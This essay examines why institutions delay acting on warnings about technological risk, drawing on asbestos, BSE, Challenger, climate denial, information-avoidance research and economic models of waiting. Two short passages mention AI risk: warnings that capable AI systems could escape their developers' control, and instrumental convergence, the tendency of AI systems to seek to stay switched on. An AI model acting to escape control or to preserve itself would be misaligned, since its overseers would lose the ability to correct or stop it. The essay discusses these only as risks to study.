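# Why institutions are slow to face uncomfortable technological risks, and what speeds them up

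## What institutional delay is and how to measure it

Institutional delay is the lag between a credible warning that a technology may do harm and effective action by a body with the power to prevent it. The lag can last generations. A British factory inspector reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers, and the British government decided to ban asbestos in 1998. Political scientists, historians and psychologists offer several explanations: people avoid information they do not want, officials sometimes wait on purpose because they expect better evidence, industries that would lose money organise against rules, and governments can give serious attention to only a few problems at a time. Disasters often shorten the lag, but it is an open question how much deadlines, insiders or well-prepared proposals can achieve without one.

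The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) is a good place to start. It collects fourteen hazard histories, and its editors asked each author when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators and others did or failed to do about it, what harm or expense resulted, and what later decision-makers could learn.

### Delay, ignorance, waiting and refusal

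An institution is a body with rules and a lasting role in decisions, such as a legislature, an agency, a company or a treaty organisation. A risk is uncomfortable for an institution if acknowledging it would oblige the institution to bear costs, admit fault or give up something it wants. The same risk can therefore be uncomfortable for one institution and not for another. *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's chapter in the agency's collection, recounts that by 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were declining to cover asbestos workers because of the presumed conditions in the industry. In 1917 the British Factory Department had looked into the same hazard and found too little evidence to justify further action. Believing the warning saved insurers money, but it would have required the Factory Department to impose costs on a growing industry.

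A slow response counts as institutional delay only if someone already had information about the risk. *Twelve late lessons*, the chapter that draws together the European Environment Agency's collection, uses the term "societal ignorance" for cases where nobody knew. Its clearest example is the damage that chlorofluorocarbons, once common in aerosols, do to the ozone layer. Nobody had considered the possibility before scientists proposed a mechanism in 1974, so no institution was late before then. The chapter uses "institutional ignorance" for cases where the information exists but has not reached the people who decide. For example, Britain's Department of Health learned of BSE, or mad cow disease, some 17 months after the agriculture ministry did. This counts as delay because part of the government already had the warning.

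Waiting can also be sensible. McConnell and ’t Hart (2019), in *Inaction and public policy*, sort official inaction into five types, one of which is deliberate waiting for critical evidence. They accept that doing nothing can be good policy when a conflict has yet to ripen or a crisis invites a knee-jerk response. Waiting is reasoned if the institution can name what it is waiting for, is doing something to find out, and will decide once it knows. The British government's handling of BSE did not meet the second condition. Officials offered reassurance on the ground that there was no evidence of the disease passing from cow to calf, but research on that question began only in 1989, three years after vets identified the disease. The research eventually showed that cows could pass it to their calves.

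The remaining category is considered refusal, in which the institution weighs the warning and declines to act for stated reasons. In the late 1970s, US regulators debated a ban on nitrites, which preserve cured meat, after scientists found that they can form carcinogens in the body. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* explains that nitrites also prevent botulism, and that no single substitute did everything they did. The regulators rejected the ban and in 1978 required lower doses and an additive that blocks the reaction that forms carcinogens.

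Waiting and avoidance are hard to tell apart from outside, since an institution that is avoiding a decision will usually describe itself as waiting. It may also be busy. In *Overlooking the obvious*, Van der Heijden and Kuipers (2026) study policymakers who fail to step in even when their own policies harm citizens, and they stress that inaction does not always mean doing nothing. The useful evidence is what the institution did with the warning during the delay.

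### Five dates

The agency's editors measured delay as the time from the identification of a problem to effective action. Recording five dates, rather than a single total, shows where the time went.

| Date | What counts as evidence |
|---|---|
| First credible warning | A dated document by a competent observer that names the hazard, the harm and the grounds for linking them |
| Official acknowledgement | A statement in the institution's own name that the risk is real, such as the finding of an official inquiry |
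| Serious agenda attention | Signs that officials are spending scarce time on the problem, such as a dedicated inquiry, hearings or a bill; press coverage alone is not enough |
| First binding rule | A law, regulation or treaty with legal force, dated by its adoption |
| Rule in effect | The date from which the rule applies, together with signs of enforcement such as inspections and prosecutions |

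The dates need not fall in this order. A government may open an inquiry (attention) before it accepts that a risk exists (acknowledgement), as happened with asbestos.

### Asbestos, 1898 to 2005

Large-scale asbestos mining began in Canada in 1879, and within twenty years manufacturers had developed more than a hundred asbestos products. The first credible warning came in 1898 from Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors. She reported lung injuries that doctors had traced to asbestos work, and wrote that the medical inspector had seen "sharp glass-like jagged" particles in the dust under a microscope. Her report appeared in the Chief Inspector's annual volume, which circulated widely among politicians. Two more women inspectors made similar observations in 1909 and 1910. According to Gee and Greenberg, officials ignored these reports even though nobody had refuted them.

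In 1906 Dr Montague Murray, a London physician, told a government inquiry into industrial diseases about a patient who said that, of the ten people working in his room when he joined it, only he was still alive. Nobody checked the claim. Murray added that employers now took more trouble over dust, so the disease was less likely than before, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list. Further Factory Department inquiries in 1912 and 1917 found insufficient evidence (Gee and Greenberg's chronology puts the first in 1911, so these dates are approximate). These findings were not a considered refusal, because Deane had already described the mortality statistics that would settle the matter and no one had collected them.

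Serious attention came in 1928, when a run of medical reports prompted a full government inquiry, and official acknowledgement followed in 1930. The inquiry examined 363 workers and found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of those with twenty or more years in the job and in none of those with under four. It probably underestimated the disease, because it left out people who had already quit through illness. The first binding rule, on dust control in factories, came in 1931, thirty-three years after Deane's report and one year after the acknowledgement.

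The fifth date is the hardest to determine. The 1931 regulations applied on paper almost at once, but the authorities brought only two prosecutions under them before 1969. The rules also covered only parts of manufacturing, leaving out insulation workers and other users whose exposure was often worse. Press coverage in 1964 started a second round of attention, which led to a new committee of inquiry in 1976 after an ombudsman's report strongly criticised the factory inspectors. The government acted on the committee's recommendations only after a 1982 television documentary about a woman with mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Ministers adopted a complete ban in 1998 and brought it into force in 1999. The EU agreed its own ban in 1999 and gave member states until 2005 to comply. *Asbestos-Related Disorders in Germany* blames industry lobbying for much of that delay.

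Besides lobbying, the slow onset of asbestos diseases caused delay. They take ten to forty years to appear, and factories were gradually getting cleaner. Evidence of harm always concerned the dustier conditions of decades earlier, so someone could always argue, as Murray had in 1906, that present conditions were safe. Nobody could test that claim for another twenty years, by which time conditions had changed again. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". Because of it, waiting for evidence could seem reasonable at each step and still go on indefinitely.

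A 1999 study for Greenpeace Netherlands, cited by Gee and Greenberg, estimated that banning asbestos in the Netherlands in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims. Greenpeace is an interested party, but an earlier ban would almost certainly have spared some people, since a few months' exposure can cause mesothelioma.

### Hindsight and false alarms

It is easy to be angry about asbestos because everyone now knows that Deane was right. All fourteen histories in the 2001 collection likewise concern warnings that proved right. The editors asked their authors to judge past decisions by "the spirit of the times", and they disclosed that most of the authors had taken part in the events they described (Greenberg, for one, helped to set up the first register of mesothelioma cases). But good faith does not correct for a selected sample, and a fair measure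 of delay would also include warnings that came to nothing. If officials in 1912 faced ten warnings that looked equally strong, and nine later came to nothing, setting the tenth aside was a much smaller failure than it looks today.

The editors looked for warnings that had proved wrong by inviting industry representatives to submit examples, but found none robust enough to use. In the European Environment Agency's second volume, published in 2013, Hansen and Tickner tested 88 cases that critics had called false alarms, including global warming and the hole in the ozone layer. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", which they set at 67 to 95%, that the risk was absent. Four cases met this test: the US swine flu vaccination programme of 1976, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, US restrictions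 on irradiating food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn against a blight. Of the rest, they classed 28 as real risks and 32 as undecided.

The evidence does not support Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that false alarms are rare compared with missed hazards and that fear of them is misplaced. Their definition excludes 11 alarms that led to no regulation, including the false claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine was linked to autism, which reduced vaccination in Britain. The Scientific Alliance makes a partly fair objection to this narrow definition in a hostile commentary on the Cambridge Network site, but it wrongly says that the chapter left the vaccine question undecided. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently. The bigger problem is that they compare a list of known missed hazards with a list of complaints about regulation, which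 cannot show how often a credible warning turns out to be true.

Allan Mazur, of Syracuse University, used a better design for his book *True Warnings and False Alarms*. He took 31 public controversies between 1948 and 1971 from an earlier researcher's list, which included both true and false warnings, and judged them using decades of later knowledge. Warnings that reached the press from scientists at orthodox institutions proved true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. Mazur also considers the harm done by acting on a false warning, which includes wasted money, needless fear and less trust in the regulator next time.

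Speed alone is not evidence of good judgement, as the US response to swine flu shows. Measured by the five dates, it did very well. In January 1976 a new flu strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one died. By 24 March President Ford had decided to vaccinate the entire US population, and Congress funded the plan about four months after the outbreak. The epidemic never came. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme over Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that was several times more common among the vaccinated. Hansen and Tickner still think the decision was defensible on the science of the day, and perhaps it was.

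### Which warning came first?

The starting date is also open to dispute, and moving it can change whether a response counts as slow. Britain took 33 years to regulate asbestos dust if the count starts with Deane's observations, but three if it starts with the medical reports of 1928. Gee and Greenberg defend the earlier date but admit that contemporaries might not have regarded a lay inspector's observations as expert opinion.

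The length of the delay also depends on which harm is measured. For lung cancer, the lecture *Pott and the prospects for prevention* describes a single case in 1935 that drew little attention, strong suspicion in 1949, and proof in 1955. The suspicion came from post-mortems that found lung cancer in 13.2% of people with asbestosis, compared with 1.3% of those with silicosis. The British government did not accept asbestos lung cancer as grounds for compensation until about thirty years after the proof. For mesothelioma, the count starts in 1960, so the delay before the 1998 ban was 38 years rather than a hundred.

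Lawyers have not settled how much evidence makes a warning credible either. The European Commission's guidance on precaution asks for "reasonable grounds for concern". *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle in European Union* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) compared 15 EU laws and court rulings and found that legislators had followed the guidance inconsistently and judges had done somewhat better. The Commission's phrase is still a usable threshold if each date is given with the harm it refers to and, where experts disagree, as a range.

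### Four cases

In the 1990s governments, led by the United States, mostly chose not to regulate the internet, a young industry whose course they could not predict. Its harms, such as those to privacy, built up gradually and were easy to overlook, while the companies that stood to lose from regulation grew from start-ups into giants.

The response to climate change was the slowest of the four, with decades between scientists' warnings and binding limits on emissions. The damage accumulates worldwide and is hard to trace to any one source, and limiting emissions threatens some of the world's richest industries.

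Experts agree that pandemics will return, but nobody knows when. The harm is invisible between outbreaks and then spreads within weeks. Preparing for pandemics mostly hurts other programs competing for the same budget, rather than a particular industry.

The AI risk case covers warnings that highly capable AI systems could help attackers or escape their developers' control. The technology changes within months, much of the feared harm has not happened, and those who would lose from restraint include the companies building the systems and governments that want the economic and military advantage. It is also the case with the least hindsight, so a count of its delays has to include warnings that may turn out to be false.

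## How people and organisations avoid unwelcome warnings

Institutions receive warnings through people, and a person who dreads a report can leave it unread. Information avoidance means choosing not to learn or attend to available information because it is unwelcome. Standard economics predicts little of this behaviour, because free information can only improve a decision and people can ignore it if it is useless. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) reviews a large body of evidence that people avoid information anyway. The paper counts a case as active avoidance only if the person knows the information exists and would turn it down even if it were free.

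That second condition excludes an official who has not found time for a long report, because reading it takes hours the official could spend on something else. An experiment by Ganguly and Tasoff does meet the condition. They offered people test results for two incurable herpes viruses, and anyone who refused the results gave up $10, so neither expense nor laziness can explain a refusal. Five per cent refused the result for the milder virus, and 16% refused the result for the one that most participants considered more serious.

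Besides people who refuse to look, Golman and colleagues describe people who glance at a headline and skip the article, and people who read everything and then draw the convenient conclusion. In a 1967 experiment, Brock and Balloun played speeches masked by static, which listeners could clear by pressing a button. Smokers worked harder to clear a speech disputing the link between smoking and cancer than one supporting it, and non-smokers did the reverse.

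Babcock and colleagues gave people the papers of a legal case and paid them for accurately predicting the judge's ruling. Those who knew which side they would represent before they read the papers made more biased predictions than those who found out afterwards. This bears on institutions because officials nearly always know which side they are on before they see the evidence.

### Investors who stop looking

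The clearest field evidence comes from investors, because their log-ins are recorded. In *Financial Attention* (2015), Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues analysed 2007 and 2008 data from a random sample of 100,000 retirement accounts at the investment company Vanguard whose owners received no paper statements. Log-ins were 9.5% lower on days after the Dow Jones share index had fallen. An earlier paper by Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi had named this the ostrich effect.

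Sicherman and colleagues could rule out several mundane explanations. The accounts were tax-exempt, so investors had no tax reason to time their log-ins, and most of the money was in mutual funds, so few investors had individual shares to pick. Over the two years, the median investor logged in on 36 days but traded on only one. Investors who held only bonds logged in more when shares fell.

The effect is modest, though, and after a one-day fall of more than about 3%, investors' demand for information outweighed their wish not to know. During the crash of late 2008, many people checked their accounts although they must have expected bad news. Not looking may even have helped some investors by keeping them from selling in a panic. Sicherman and colleagues expect professional portfolio managers to behave differently, which matters here because government officials are more like professional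 managers than like retirement savers.

### Three kinds of denial

Institutions that are slow to act on a risk have often already received the warning. In *States of Denial* (2001), the sociologist Stanley Cohen studied how people and governments respond to knowledge of atrocities, and he classified denials by what people deny. In literal denial, they reject the fact. In interpretive denial, they accept that something happened but give it another meaning, often with a euphemism, as when a government calls a forced expulsion a transfer of population. In implicatory denial, they accept the fact and its meaning but deny that it obliges them to act. Cohen adds that some denials are true, so identifying one does not settle who is right.

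Cohen had seen these forms of denial follow one another in the early 1990s, when he worked on a report for the Israeli human rights organisation B'Tselem about the torture of Palestinian detainees. Officials replied that the torture did not happen, that B'Tselem was biased, that something did happen but was not torture, and that it was justified anyway. Liberals who believed the report were uneasy but not outraged, and the subject soon stopped being news.

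These distinctions help to explain where delays occur on the five-point timeline. Literal and interpretive denial delay official acknowledgement. Implicatory denial can delay everything after it, and outsiders find it harder to spot because the institution's statements are by then correct. Britain's barely enforced asbestos rules of 1931 fit this description.

Kari Norgaard's *We Don't Really Want to Know* is the best-known study of implicatory denial. She chose Norway because the usual excuses for ignoring climate change were weak in a country whose people were rich, well educated, politically active and keen newspaper readers. From June 2000 to May 2001 she studied a rural community of about 14,000 people, which she calls Bygdaby. She watched local television news, attended meetings and interviewed 46 people from six of the nine active local political parties.

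The winter was unusually warm, with November five degrees Celsius above the thirty-year average. The ice on the lake was so thin that a woman fell through and drowned, and the ski resort opened on 26 December with a single run of artificial snow. Norway's three largest newspapers carried 34 stories on climate change in three months. Residents linked the weather to global warming, and Norgaard met nobody who dismissed the issue as insignificant. Yet it did not come up in the local newspaper, or in the strategy meetings of political, volunteer and environmental groups that she attended. "We live in one way and we think in another," a teacher told her. Norgaard calls this condition a "double reality" in *Climate Change in the Age of Numbing*, an extract from her later book.

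Residents told stories that made what they knew about climate change easier to live with, such as that Norway was a small country and that America was much worse. The national government contributed by arguing that Norwegian oil and gas were cleaner than the alternatives and so good for the climate. Meanwhile, Norway had trebled its oil and gas production in ten years and dropped its target for stabilising national emissions. In *Implicatory denial*, Norgaard (2017) also argues that governments encourage such denial to preserve social stability.

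Norgaard's study is vivid, but it cannot show that denial caused the inaction, as she acknowledges. She also chose her interviewees partly for how well they could express their views, so they may not represent the town. The inaction may have a more ordinary explanation. One resident said that many people think they can do nothing about the problem, and as individuals they were right, since no household in Bygdaby could noticeably change the climate. Oil revenue is also reason enough for a government to defend oil, even without denial.

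The study made it much harder to believe that more information would have been enough. In *My 2011 'Climate Book of the Year'* (2026), the climate researcher Mike Hulme credits Norgaard with overturning the view that public apathy comes from ignorance or a lack of care. Her observations of the meetings are the part of the study most relevant to institutions, because local groups decide at such meetings what to work on.

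### Disliking the remedy

People sometimes doubt that a problem exists because they dislike the proposed remedy. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) reports four studies of this reaction. Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014) describes the main climate experiment, in which participants read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century and then evaluated a policy for dealing with it. When the policy was a carbon tax or some other regulation, 22% of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 55% when the policy relied on the free market, for example through green technology. The type of policy made no difference to Democrats' beliefs.

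Liberals did something similar. Supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often violent break-ins happened when the proposed answer was looser gun laws.

The three experiments had between 120 and 188 participants each, and the climate result depends on the Republicans among them, so the true gap could be much smaller than 33 points. People may also have used the temperature question to register their dislike of the tax. Surveys of larger groups cannot settle the matter. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that belief in climate change strongly predicted support for climate policy among 458 Democrats and 433 Republicans, but they point out that disliking the policy could reduce the belief.

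If people do resist warnings whose remedies they dislike, the effect should be strong in institutions, where accepting a risk can trigger a legal duty or a large bill. Critics who pair every warning with the most painful remedy would also make the warning harder to accept. Party loyalty can also lead people to dismiss a warning. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) quote Robert Inglis, a Republican who spent his first six years in Congress, from 1993 to 1999, calling climate change "hooey". "I hadn't looked into the science," he said. He was put off because Al Gore, then the Democratic vice-president, was for it, so dislike of any remedy was only an indirect reason.

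### Worry, and what people think others think

Another common explanation for neglect is that people can only worry about so much, so a new threat displaces an old one. Linville and Fischer proposed the idea in 1991, and the psychologist Elke Weber later applied this "finite pool of worry" to climate change. COVID-19 provided an unusually good test. Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 (*Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, 2021). They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and respondents rated climate change a bigger threat than the virus.

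Sisco and colleagues (2023) found, using Twitter posts and surveys from the United States, Italy and China, that people who became more worried about COVID-19 did not become less worried about climate change. Often the two worries rose together, but people paid less attention to climate change. An institution can therefore drop a subject because other matters take up its time, even when its staff and the public care about it as much as before.

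Some critics of warnings about AI argue that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 participants. Headlines about catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more.

People also misjudge what others think. Pluralistic ignorance is the psychologists' term for a situation in which most members of a group hold a view but wrongly believe that most others don't share it. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked 6,119 Americans about climate policies such as a carbon tax and a requirement for renewable electricity. Between 66% and 80% supported such policies, but their average guess at national support was between 37% and 43%. People who believe they are in a minority tend to keep quiet, which leads others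 to underestimate how common their view is.

Politicians' offices can misjudge public opinion. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2019) surveyed about a hundred senior aides in the US Congress and compared their guesses about constituents' opinions with estimates from polling. The guesses were poor on all five issues, including limits on carbon emissions, and worse among aides who had more contact with business groups. The aides may well have thought they knew the answer, so this is not information avoidance in the strict sense. But a legislator who overestimates the opposition to a rule has a reason to put it off.

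### Silence inside organisations

Some warnings never reach senior managers, who then have no need to avoid them. *Organizational Silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) describes how this happens. Managers dislike criticism, and many also believe that employees are self-interested and that management knows best. They therefore centralise decisions and create few channels for employees to report bad news. Employees conclude that speaking up is pointless or dangerous, and they pass this belief on to newcomers.

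Morrison and Milliken's 2000 paper was theoretical. They and a colleague, Hewlin, then interviewed 40 employees, and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Their most common fear was being labelled negative. Forty interviews cannot establish how common silence is, but they show how ordinary the motives are. Nobody has to be in denial, because the employee knows about the problem but stays quiet out of caution, and the manager does not know about it. The European Environment Agency has called this institutional ignorance.

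Agreement, like fear, can keep a group from finding out that it is wrong. Golman and colleagues describe a model by the economist Roland Bénabou in which people in a group moving towards unanimity find it sensible to adopt the shared belief without checking it. Nobody then gathers new information that could show the belief is wrong.

### Challenger, 1977 to 1986

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel booster rockets, because cold weather had made the joint's pair of rubber O-rings too stiff to seal properly. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, reconstructs the history of these joints and describes in detail how an organisation got used to a warning.

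A 1977 test showed that ignition pressure made the joint open slightly, although the designers had expected it to close. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, objected to the design in writing. NASA and the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, decided that the second ring would hold if the first failed.

Hot gas eroded one of the rings on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981. The designers had not expected any erosion. Engineers measured the damage, calculated how much rubber a ring could lose and still seal, and found that the loss was well within that limit. They took a sign that the joint was not working as designed and treated it as evidence of a safety margin. Vaughan considers this the crucial step, and the engineers repeated it each time they found new damage.

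In December 1982 NASA reclassified the joint as having no dependable backup, which meant that a single failure could destroy the shuttle. Managers signed a waiver and the flights continued. Erosion appeared again in 1984, and by then reviewers treated it as an expected and acceptable risk.

In January 1985 a shuttle flew after several very cold nights, with the O-rings at 53°F (12°C), and soot got past the first ring in two booster joints. On a flight that April, gas burned through a first ring and damaged the second. NASA formally restricted launches, but the manager of the booster programme waived the restriction for each flight that followed. In July the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his superiors in a memo that a joint failure could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". Thiokol set up a team to fix the joint, but its members complained that they could not get the people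 and materials they needed.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, forecasters expected temperatures well below freezing at the launch site. In a telephone conference, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F. NASA's managers objected that the evidence was inconclusive, since gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. One of them asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's side asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty, during which a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then voted to recommend launching, with no vote for the engineers. The NASA officials who gave final approval never heard about the disagreement.

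The data that could have settled the argument about launching Challenger in the cold were already in the companies' files. The engineers had looked mainly at the flights with damaged O-rings, which showed no obvious pattern with temperature. The presidential commission that investigated the accident plotted every flight on one graph and found that all four launches at 63°F or below had ring damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

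That graph would have been easy to draw, but there is no sign that anyone chose not to draw it, so its absence does not meet Golman and colleagues' definition of information avoidance. The case was closer to Cohen's interpretive denial, except that the engineers who called erosion acceptable appear to have believed it was. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. The people involved followed NASA's procedures, and each decision looked reasonable by a standard that the previous decision had loosened.

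The commission put more weight on management pressure and the failure to pass objections upwards, and many of the engineers agreed. Vaughan replied that the managers had nothing to gain from losing a shuttle. Both are probably right about different periods, since normalisation better explains the patient, well-documented acceptance of erosion from 1981 to 1985, while pressure better explains why a recommendation was reversed in half an hour after the customer complained.

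Hindsight is a problem here, as it was with asbestos. Engineers routinely accept small anomalies, usually without harm, but Vaughan studied a case in which seven people died. NASA did repeat the pattern, though. Foam insulation struck shuttles on many flights, and managers came to treat the damage as a maintenance matter. In 2003, one strike led to the loss of Columbia and its crew of seven.

### Ignorance as an asset

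NASA's managers would presumably have wanted to know that the joint was about to fail, but an organisation is sometimes better off not knowing. The sociologist Linsey McGoey calls this strategic ignorance, notably in *The Unknowers* (2019). Her early research concerned the British medicines regulator, which was slow to establish whether some common antidepressants increased suicidal behaviour. She argued that uncertainty protected the regulator, because a clear finding would have exposed its earlier failure to notice.

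Experiments show that avoiding information can be a calculated choice. Golman and colleagues describe a bargaining game by Poulsen and Roos in which the second player could look at the first player's demand before making their own. Looking weakened the second player's position if the first player knew about it. When the choice was public, over 80% of second players eventually declined to look. When it was private, over 80% looked. The information itself didn't make them uncomfortable. They only wanted the first player to believe they didn't have it.

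Firms can arrange the same protection. Golman and colleagues give the example of a consulting firm that pays large bonuses for long hours and never checks whether the hours its staff bill are physically possible. Its executives can truthfully say they did not know about any fraud. Cohen describes organisations in which each level keeps itself uninformed about the others. Outsiders tend to go easy on people who should have known about a wrong but did not, which makes the strategy worthwhile.

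### From laboratory subjects to officials

Most of this research concerns students, savers, patients and members of the public, but some involves people with power. Golman and colleagues cite studies in which managers avoided arguments against decisions they had provisionally made. The strongest evidence on officials comes from Baekgaard and colleagues (2019), who ran survey experiments with 954 Danish politicians. The politicians saw satisfaction figures for two service providers and had to say which had done better. When the labels showed that one provider was public and the other private, politicians tended to misread the figures in favour of the kind they preferred. Giving them more evidence made their prior attitudes matter more.

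Experience and responsibility therefore do not remove the bias, at least on a subject as ideological as privatisation. But an institution has checks that an individual lacks, such as files, auditors and rivals, and one colleague who reads the report may be enough to make the others face its warning. An institution can also do worse than any of its members would alone, as when fifty people know about a problem and each assumes that raising it is someone else's job.

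It is hard to tell whether avoidance explains anything that incentives do not. Cohen thought that political denial was mostly cynical and calculated, and that the half-knowing state that interested him was more typical of the general public. A minister who understands a risk may still do nothing, because the costs of acting fall before the next election and the benefits after it. Voters seldom reward prevention, which gives the minister little reason to act. Companies that pay for research to cast doubt on a hazard usually understand it already.

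Private records are the best way to tell whether incentives or avoidance caused a delay. If internal papers show that an institution accepted a risk it denied in public, incentives are enough to explain the delay. If they show that staff turned down free information, or stopped a study when the early results were bad, avoidance becomes more plausible. Often they show only that nobody asked about the risk. The British officials who did not act on Lucy Deane's asbestos warning could have collected the mortality statistics she described, but that would have taken money and staff, so their failure to do it does not prove that they feared the answer.

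An institution that is avoiding a fact may change course once someone makes the fact impossible to overlook, just as the 2008 crash made investors look at their accounts again. But one that already knows the fact needs another reason to act, such as legal liability or losing an election.

Research on AI offers little direct evidence on whether people avoid unwelcome warnings, since most surveys measure how worried people are about AI rather than whether they avoid information about it. The closest evidence is Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts. It found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. The least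 concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

Experts who have not studied the arguments about a technological danger may be avoiding them, or they may disagree with the warnings, since people seldom study arguments about a danger they consider remote. To separate the two, a researcher could offer experts a free summary of the arguments and see who declines it, as Ganguly and Tasoff did with test results. This would show only how individual experts behave. The companies and governments that employ them would still have commercial and strategic reasons to delay acting on what their staff had read.

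## Deliberate waiting and the early internet

Officials sometimes accept that a warning may be right and decide to wait. The argument for waiting is that early rules rest on poor knowledge and can lock in mistakes, while later rules can correct whatever harm appears.

American internet law of the 1990s supports the claims about poor knowledge and lock-in. In 1996 Congress made it a crime to display "indecent" material online where minors could see it. The Supreme Court struck down the ban a year later, partly because most websites had no practical way to check a visitor's age, so the law would have silenced speech between adults. Export rules that treated strong encryption as a weapon did longer-lasting damage, because they led American companies to build weakened encryption into software they sold abroad. The government relaxed the rules in 2000, but in 2015 researchers found that many websites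 still accepted the weak keys and that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

Legal uncertainty can also discourage useful work. The economist Joshua Gans (2024) cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability law.

The claim that later rules can correct the harm is the weakest of the three.

### Collingridge's dilemma

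The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that people and institutions adjust their behaviour to a technology as it spreads, and some gain an interest in defending it. It also describes cases where control caught up. Regulators let millions of polluting cars onto the road before cleaning them up, but they understood exhaust fumes, and growing traffic made the argument for control easier to win. Airlines became very safe because fairly few operators, all competent, built precautions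 into their equipment and routines. The article predicts more trouble where the harm depends on how people respond to an innovation, or where the technology is a loose and expanding set of capabilities. The internet fits both descriptions. Even in the easier cases, catching up works only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor permanent.

Collingridge thought control was possible. He advised decision-makers to keep several technical options open and to favour technologies whose mistakes they could correct. On that view, a government that waits should make sure it can still act later.

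### When waiting pays

Economists treat the ability to decide later as an option with its own value. Suppose a rule would cost 50 and nobody could recover the money afterwards. The technology has an even chance of being harmless. If it is harmful, it will do 20 of damage in the coming year and 100 after that, unless a rule stops it. Evidence will settle the question by the end of the year.

Waiting a year has the lowest average cost, at 35, compared with 50 for adopting the rule now and 60 for never adopting it. Half the time waiting costs nothing, and half the time society suffers 20 of damage and then pays 50 for the rule. Changing any one of several assumptions would change which option is best.

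| Assumption | Rule now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 50 | 35 |
| The first year's damage is lasting and comes to 60 | 50 | 55 |
| The industry grows, and the later rule costs 90 | 50 | 55 |
| The industry has a four-in-five chance of blocking the later rule | 50 | 55 |
| No evidence arrives during the year | 50 | 60 |

Waiting is better when *p*(*D* + *K*) is less than *K*, where *p* is the chance of harm, *K* is the cost of the rule and *D* is the damage during the wait. Waiting is therefore easier to justify when harm is unlikely. If the rule costs 50 and the chance of harm is one in ten, acting at once is cheaper only if the damage during the wait exceeds 450.

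Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, developed a fuller version for pollution. In his model, the harm from each unit of pollution changes unpredictably, and the government should act once it reaches a critical level. If the cost of the policy cannot be recovered, that level is the ordinary break-even point multiplied by *γ*/(*γ* − 1), where *γ* is a number above 1 that falls as uncertainty grows. When *γ* is 2, the harm must reach twice the break-even point. Pindyck adds that permanent damage lowers the critical level, because it makes early action worth more than it is in a standard calculation. The economist Charles Sims argues that the effect of unrecoverable policy costs is often stronger, but he is writing about environmental policy, and the size of both effects varies.

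Waiting also has to produce knowledge to be worthwhile. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, found that society should adopt a risky technology gradually if it can learn about the risks over time. Gans objects that some harms, such as misinformation, appear only when people use the technology, so society can't learn about them by holding it back and may even have a reason to speed up adoption. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* shows that his argument weakens if nobody can undo the rollout.

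In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning both from use and from the passage of time. They conclude that a regulator should cap how fast a technology can scale up and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. The cap works even if the company knows more than the regulator, because a company that privately becomes worried can always go slower than the limit. Their model assumes that the regulator can enforce the cap.

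Under a stricter test from research on business investment, cited in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a delay counts as an option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to act later, limited losses in the meantime and a real decision to make at the end. The American government's handling of the early internet only partly met these conditions.

### Warnings before the internet existed

In April 1967, Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, explained how outsiders might eavesdrop on shared computers or steal their files. This was two years before the first link of the Arpanet, the internet's forerunner. In the same paper, *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (Ware, 1967), he asked whether a foreign intelligence service might target a computer network, and he treated security and privacy as the military and civilian versions of one problem.

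That October the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), set up a task force on protecting classified information in shared computers. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), acknowledged that readers would take it as an authoritative Defense Department view. It did not reach the general public until it was reissued in 1979.

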